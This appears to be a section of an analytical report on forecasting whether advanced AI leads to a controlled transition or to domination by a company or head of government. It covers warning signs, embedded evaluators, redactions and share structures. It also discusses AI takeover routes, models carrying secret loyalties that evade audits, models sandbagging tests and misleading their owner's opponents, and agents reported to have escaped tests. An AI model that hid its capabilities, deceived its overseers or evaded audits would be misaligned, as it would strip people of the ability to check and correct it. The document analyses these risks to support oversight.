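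Comparisons between routes within one person's forecast may be more reliable than the total probability. If nonplus overestimated the probability of every route by a factor of three, heads of government would still be a greater danger than company leaders acting alone. That would be a reason to give limits on heads of government at least as much attention as limits on company leaders. The comparison would be unreliable if nonplus had misjudged one route in particular, for example by overestimating how closely governments watch AI companies.

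Breaking a forecast into parts also helps people see why they disagree. Two forecasters who give totals of 5% and 40% might agree about everything except whether AI could defeat nuclear-armed rivals, and could then focus on the evidence about submarines and missile defence. Nonplus ends with the questions whose answers would most change the estimates, so critics can challenge particular assumptions instead of just offering a different overall guess.

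## Signs that would tell a controlled transition from domination

A useful indicator is clearly more likely on one path than on the other, appears while people can still act on it, and is hard to fake. Tanks around a parliament are strong evidence of a coup, but they come too late to be much help. A company's promise to share control of its AI comes early, but a company that meant to keep control could make the same promise.

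Early signs tend to be weak, because the first steps towards domination look much like ordinary ambition. Forecasters will therefore usually have to combine several of them, which is easy to do badly.

### How far one sign should move a forecast

Suppose someone gives domination a 20% chance and a controlled transition 80%, ignoring other outcomes for simplicity. The 20% is close to nonplus's estimate of 23%, though that figure has conditions attached. Suppose too that a certain sign appears on 60% of the paths to domination and 20% of the controlled ones. Out of 100 possible futures, the sign appears in 12 of the 20 that end in domination and in 16 of the other 80. Anyone who sees it is in one of those 28 futures, so

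probability of domination = 12 ÷ (12 + 16) = 43%

If the forecaster looks for the sign and it isn't there, the probability falls to 11%.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability of domination from 43% to 69% if it were independent of the first, but signs are rarely independent. Suppose a company stops releasing its best model and also lets only a few of its staff use it. A single decision to restrict access to the model would produce both signs. If the staff restriction appears in 90% of the domination futures where the company has stopped releasing its best model, and in 75% of the controlled transitions where it has done so, seeing the restriction as well raises the probability only from 43% to 47%.

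Faking weakens reassuring signs in particular. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system has a secret loyalty, and an audit passes 90% of honest systems and 30% of compromised ones. A pass would lower that chance to about 8%. If plotters learned to get 80% of compromised systems through the audit, a pass would lower it only to 18%, and nobody could tell from the certificate that the audit had become less reliable.

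A long list of signs of domination will also produce false alarms. If eight independent signs each appear in 20% of controlled transitions, at least one will appear in 83% of them. Someone who expects domination will therefore usually find a sign of it, so forecasters should choose their signs in advance and also count the ones that fail to appear.

### Eight signs, in the order of the steps

The table follows the four steps to total control. Its last column gives rough readings for late 2026.

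| Step | Sign | Towards domination | In a controlled transition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | The leader's margin | Grows quickly | Stays small, or others can inspect the leader | Top American companies are close together |
| Lead | Gap between internal and released models | Widens, and outsiders don't know by how much | Stays small, or auditors and legislators know its size | Companies have stronger unreleased models |
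| Superiority | Who may use the best systems | A few executives or officials, unmonitored | Many customers, or several independent institutions | Companies sell most of their top models but restrict some |
| Independence | Whom military and government AI obeys | One person, even against the law | The law first, with several people able to refuse | Unsettled |
| Independence | Number of suppliers | One, or several that use the same model | Several, with different models | Several |
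| Entrenchment | Whether outsiders can inspect and publish | Evaluators lose access or cannot publish | Evaluators see what staff see and publish it | Wider access, but heavy redaction |
| Entrenchment | Whether courts and legislatures can stop an order | Officials ignore or evade them | Rulings and votes change what officials do | Courts still rule against the government, with mixed results |
| Entrenchment | Whether power can change hands | Leaders cannot lose their positions | Voters, boards or courts can remove them | Founders hold most votes at Anthropic; government faces its next large test in 2028 |

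The test in 2028 is the American presidential election, when an outgoing administration might have far more AI in its agencies than any before it.

The readings for military AI and suppliers come mainly from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot" for extreme power concentration. The dispute is hard to interpret. A government is more likely to punish a supplier for setting limits if it is moving toward domination. But the government did this openly, one court struck down part of the punishment, and other suppliers were available, all of which are more likely where power can still be contested. A more informative sign would be how a military AI system ranks the law against its commander's orders, and who can change that ranking. A government could have good reasons to keep the ranking secret, but it could still show it to legislators from more than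 one party.

Counting suppliers can mislead because it ignores their shares. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares. Dividing one by the index gives the effective number of equal-sized suppliers. An army that buys a quarter of its AI from each of four companies has four effective suppliers. If it buys 85% from one and 5% from each of the others, it has only about 1.4. Neither figure accounts for whether all four companies build on the same model.

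### What companies keep to themselves

The leader's margin is easy to misread because nearly all public comparisons use released models. Forethought noted in April 2025 that nobody required companies to disclose what their internal models could do. It also warned that once progress sped up, delaying release by a few months could hide an enormous gap.

Such a delay may be under way. In *USA* (2026), a written exchange in the UK Parliament, a Conservative MP asked on 30 November about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. A company might pause to finish its safety work or to pull ahead in private. The pause would look much more worrying if Anthropic used the unreleased model to build its successor and told nobody outside than if it stopped internal use too, or let evaluators watch.

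Even a released model can have abilities that its customers never see, as James Tillman explains in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of the research group Forethought. Many models do better when they use more computing power on a task, for example by reasoning for longer. Earlier models stopped improving once they used about as much per task as they had used in training, but some newer ones keep improving well beyond that point. Tillman calls this compute extrapolation, and he thinks companies began to master it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields.

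If Tillman is right, a company with enough chips could have a large private advantage even if it sold everyone the same model it used itself. Suppose an outside evaluator can spend $1,000 on each test task, while the company can spend $10 million on one important problem, such as finding a better training method. The evaluator would learn little from its tests about what the company could do with that much money. The company's advantage over its customers would then depend on its chips as well as its model.

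Tests can fall short even without this difficulty. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly in line with earlier progress, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Outsiders therefore depended on Anthropic to tell them how far ahead it was.

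### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the information and publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators should understand how AI tests can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

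The six METR staff have stronger rights than earlier reviewers had. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its August risk report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto the new team's findings. But it can require redactions of some sensitive material, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced similar arrangements in its November post *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Four organisations, including METR, can publish independently about agreed subjects, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

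Giving outsiders this much access is burdensome and hard to fake, so it is a fairly good sign. Little of the evidence has reached the public, which is less reassuring. METR also studied risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year, and reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. By November, Anthropic was redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative about automated research. Anthropic had not necessarily become more secretive, since evaluators with deeper access see more that a competitor would want.

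METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which lists important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, because readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the redacted material in a METR report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, writing in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter of the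 same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that the risk of publication does not rule out showing the evidence to legislators in private.

Anthropic's answer will be only moderately informative. A company that accepted outside checks would be more likely to share a confidential copy than one that did not. But Anthropic might refuse even if it accepted such checks, because committees sometimes leak and it is not a British company. A refusal to show the same material to the US Congress would be more worrying.

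Secrecy can also change what the public believes about the size of a trend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The numbers are close, but the public version left out the company's uncertainty about whether the figure had already reached two.

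Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot restrain Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to grant it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in the same research centre as some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would force METR to withdraw from the work.

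The strongest point is that METR's evaluators lack authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot remove them. METR's access therefore does little to stop a company that has decided to seize power. But if the company suddenly ended that access, it would be one of the better early signs available, because outsiders would notice and a company with nothing to hide would have less reason to do it.

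Developers' relations with government testers are harder to interpret. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. In December, the government told Parliament that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before release. Both statements can be true if the refusal was an exception, but outsiders cannot easily establish whether it was.

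### Votes, laws and summits

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, but its new shareholders have almost no control. Fortune described the structure in October in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. A trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold one share through a company, and that share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

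This structure could protect a cautious company from investors who want faster growth, but it also means that investors could not remove founders who became reckless or hungry for power. Checking the founders would then depend on the trust, and its behaviour would be better evidence of whether it could do so than its formal powers are. If its directors overruled the founders on something important and the founders gave way, that would show that someone could still check them. Years without such a dispute would show much less, since the directors might simply have agreed with the founders.

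Amodei has also asked governments to restrain his industry. In September he called for companies to "pace the frontier". In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a government power to block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules for their own benefit, according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

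A company might propose rules requiring pauses in AI development because it fears its own technology or because it wants to burden smaller competitors. The rules' effects are therefore more informative than who proposed them. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and every company must wait 90 days at the same level of AI. The rival catches up during the leader's wait, but then has to wait too while the leader moves on. The leader would keep its three-month lead, but outsiders would have three more months to examine each new model before it helped to build another. Regulatory capture would be more likely if the burden fell mainly on small companies, or if officials could exempt a favoured company.

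The American government has so far relied mostly on pledges. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a promise is easy to make, so the access that Anthropic and OpenAI later granted is better evidence than their signatures.

In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). Officials who understand AI could notice if a company tried to seize power, and nonplus's estimate assumes that they would. But the most likely routes in that estimate involve heads of government, and a task force run by an intelligence chief would give a president knowledge and contacts that Congress lacked. If legislators from both parties could question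 the task force's staff, that would be a better sign of a controlled transition than its existence alone.

Since August, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, over agents that had escaped their tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

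That argument matters for predicting domination because blocking sales does little to restrain a company that keeps its best model for its own use, and that is when outside power is most needed. If the Commission won access to internal models, that would be a substantial sign of accountability. An investigation limited to products on sale would make the gap between internal and released models no easier to see.

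British legislators have mostly asked questions. Parliament summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing in September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026). The chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She also called it a clear conflict of interest that the chair of a public research-funding body, a former adviser to the prime minister, would keep his post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Companies in many industries hire well-connected people, so this appointment is weak evidence of anything unusual. The evidence would be stronger if governments began to drop inquiries into the companies that hired their advisers.

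The United States and China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to the Voice of America article *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, no written statement released afterwards included this. Neither country can check an unwritten promise. Talks are somewhat more likely where rivals accept that neither will dominate, but a government trying to gain time would also be willing to talk. Allowing inspectors into each other's data centres would be much stronger evidence that the two countries accept this.

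### Davidson's list and what it leaves open

In July 2025, Davidson told Cognitive Revolution that he did not have an amazing answer to how people could tell that the risk of an AI-enabled coup was rising. He suggested most of the signs in the table, as well as AI companies' revenues and wealth. He would also use measures that political scientists already track, such as fair elections, press freedom, censorship and government surveillance.

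Davidson is especially worried about AI that can design powerful weapons. It would be dangerous if a company or a few officials could use it without anyone else knowing what they were making. He does not think the public needs to see such work. Legislators or judges could oversee it instead, but they would need to be able to notice if someone was making weapons loyal to a single person.

The spread of AI through the army and government is not enough to tell a controlled transition from domination. Davidson thinks the danger could peak and then fall. If the AI systems running the state all refused to help anyone seize power illegally, a coup might become harder than it is now. A country halfway through automating its army might therefore be heading for either outcome, and a forecaster would need to know what its AI systems had been trained to refuse.

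Davidson also proposed testing how well audits work by having one team hide a secret loyalty in a model and another try to find it. Researchers could vary what the searchers see, such as the training data or the developers' code, and record how often they succeed. The results would give the share of compromised systems that pass, which is one of the figures the earlier calculation needs, and show which kinds of access auditors should insist on. He said in 2025 that he knew of no outside organisation working on such certification.

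Davidson expected many of these signs to get worse by default, and his 10% estimate for a coup in the United States already allows for that, so seeing them should raise the estimate only a little.

### An index of power over AI

Political scientists score countries on how democratic they are, but no similar measure covers power over AI. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It treats power as a relationship between two parties, so a company may have much power over universities but little over its government.

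For each pair they would record six things:

- the resources that one party has, such as data or money
- the means by which it uses them, such as passing laws
- the actions by the other party that it can affect
- how far it changes the probability of those actions
- what exerting the influence costs it
- what complying costs the other party

Suppose a company would withdraw a model 10% of the time without a government order and 80% of the time with one. The government's degree of power over that decision would be the difference, 70 percentage points. If that figure fell year after year, the company would be getting harder for the government to control, even if no law had changed.

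Kim and colleagues start with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. From recent trends in investment and models, they judge that the technology sector is gaining power over the others. Their index is still a concept with no measurements. They want experts from each group to choose the measures by the Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues also used. Kim and colleagues favor it because its anonymity helps keep more powerful participants from dominating the discussion. They think a government should have more power to make regulations than a company does, so they do not aim for equal power.

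The index would be most useful for spotting slow changes that no single event reveals, and probably less useful for predicting a takeover by a few people. A coup inside a government might not change the government's power over companies, and a chief executive could take over a laboratory without changing the technology sector's power. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are not uniform and say the final index could divide them further. To detect domination, it would need separate entries for presidents, legislatures, courts, armies and individual companies.

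They also accept that the measures will be imperfect. Counting press releases, for example, shows how often someone tries to set the political agenda, but not whether they succeed. An actor who knew the formula could issue fewer press releases and keep the same influence. And if the index came out once a year, a company might pull far ahead between editions.

### When governments could no longer restrain AI

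Another way to judge the path is to ask whether governments could still restrain AI development if they wanted to. In *The Closing Window*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) imagines an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing power and places large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. He lists 15 ways such an agreement could become harder or impossible to enforce.

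| Group | Examples | How reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and monitoring chips | Smuggling; chips in secret military sites; tampering with monitors | Mostly difficult |
| Limits on training stop working | Training spread over many small sites; better algorithms | Difficult to almost impossible |
| Dangerous models already exist | Someone trains, releases or loses control of one | Almost impossible |
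| Politics | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; states refusing inspection | Some reversible, some difficult |

Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse. They are better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need far less computing power, and the creation or release of dangerous models, including ones that can survive without human help. He rates company influence, refusal of inspections, weak enforcement and tampering with monitors as reversible.

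Creating a dangerous model is such an important step because running one takes so little hardware. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The largest open models are about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable drive. Training also creates many copies of the model, so a government could never be sure that a rival had deleted them all.

By various estimates, better algorithms divide the computing power needed for a given ability by between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need ten in about eight years at the slow end of that range, or in little more than two at the fast end. Even a government that knew exactly which model it wanted to prevent could therefore have between two and eight years before small, hidden sites could train it.

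Barnett concludes that "there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return". He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, and keeping inspectors inside AI companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. He argues that these steps would cost little and would not commit anyone to halting AI development.

His conclusion is convincing about exact thresholds, since nobody knows how many smuggled chips would be too many. But a sign can be useful without marking a threshold, as in the calculation that moved 20% to 43%. Growing numbers of untracked chips would be a reason to think control was slipping, even if nobody could say exactly when it became impossible.

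Some of Barnett's advice also conflicts with other ways of preventing domination. He wants to keep chip production in few hands and discourage direct sales to small buyers, because a few large sites are easier to monitor. But they would also be easier for a president or a company to seize. Whether concentrated hardware is a good or bad sign depends on whether several governments inspect it or a single ruler controls it, so a forecaster would need to record who inspects and controls the hardware as well as how concentrated it is.

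### How a warning could fail

Secrecy is the most obvious problem, and it affects the most important signs. A company might hide its progress to protect trade secrets, to keep dangerous knowledge from criminals, or to prepare a takeover, and outsiders would see the same lack of evidence in each case. They can still learn something from who has access to the hidden work. A plot would be much harder to hide if several independent bodies had access and could warn others without permission.

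A sign may also arrive too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published that judgement on 5 November, almost four months later. If research were running at ten times its ordinary speed, that delay would equal about three years of ordinary progress, and the review would describe models the company had long since replaced. Giving evaluators continuous access would help if they could raise an alarm before finishing a report.

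People could also manipulate the information. Forethought warns that a model with a secret loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests to hide how capable it was. It could also give its owner's opponents misleading advice. If analysts in several countries used the same model to interpret satellite images, company accounts and test results, their reports might agree but all be wrong for the same reason. Some signs should therefore come from sources that the leading AI does not control, such as electricity use, in-person inspections and conversations with employees who have legal protection.

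Emergency powers are particularly hard to interpret. Forethought expects that war, a pandemic or political unrest could lead a government to introduce AI quickly, with little oversight. A leader might do this to meet a real danger or to gain control, and in either case might at first bypass the legislature, restrict information and insist that machines follow orders without delay.

Two historical cases show what to look for. In May 1940 the British government took sweeping powers over people and property. It detained people without trial and held no general election until the war in Europe was over. But Parliament kept meeting, voted each year on whether to postpone the election, and could have removed the prime minister. Winston Churchill lost the July 1945 election and left office. In Germany, a decree issued after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 suspended civil liberties "until further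 notice". The police arrested thousands of the government's opponents within weeks, and the decree was still in force when the regime fell in 1945.

An expiry date on emergency powers would be a more useful sign than their size, especially if a legislature that the leader did not control had to renew them. The equivalent for AI would be a date on which emergency systems stop working unless several institutions reapprove them. A leader could still extend the date, but would have to do so publicly, and people outside the government would have some time to object.
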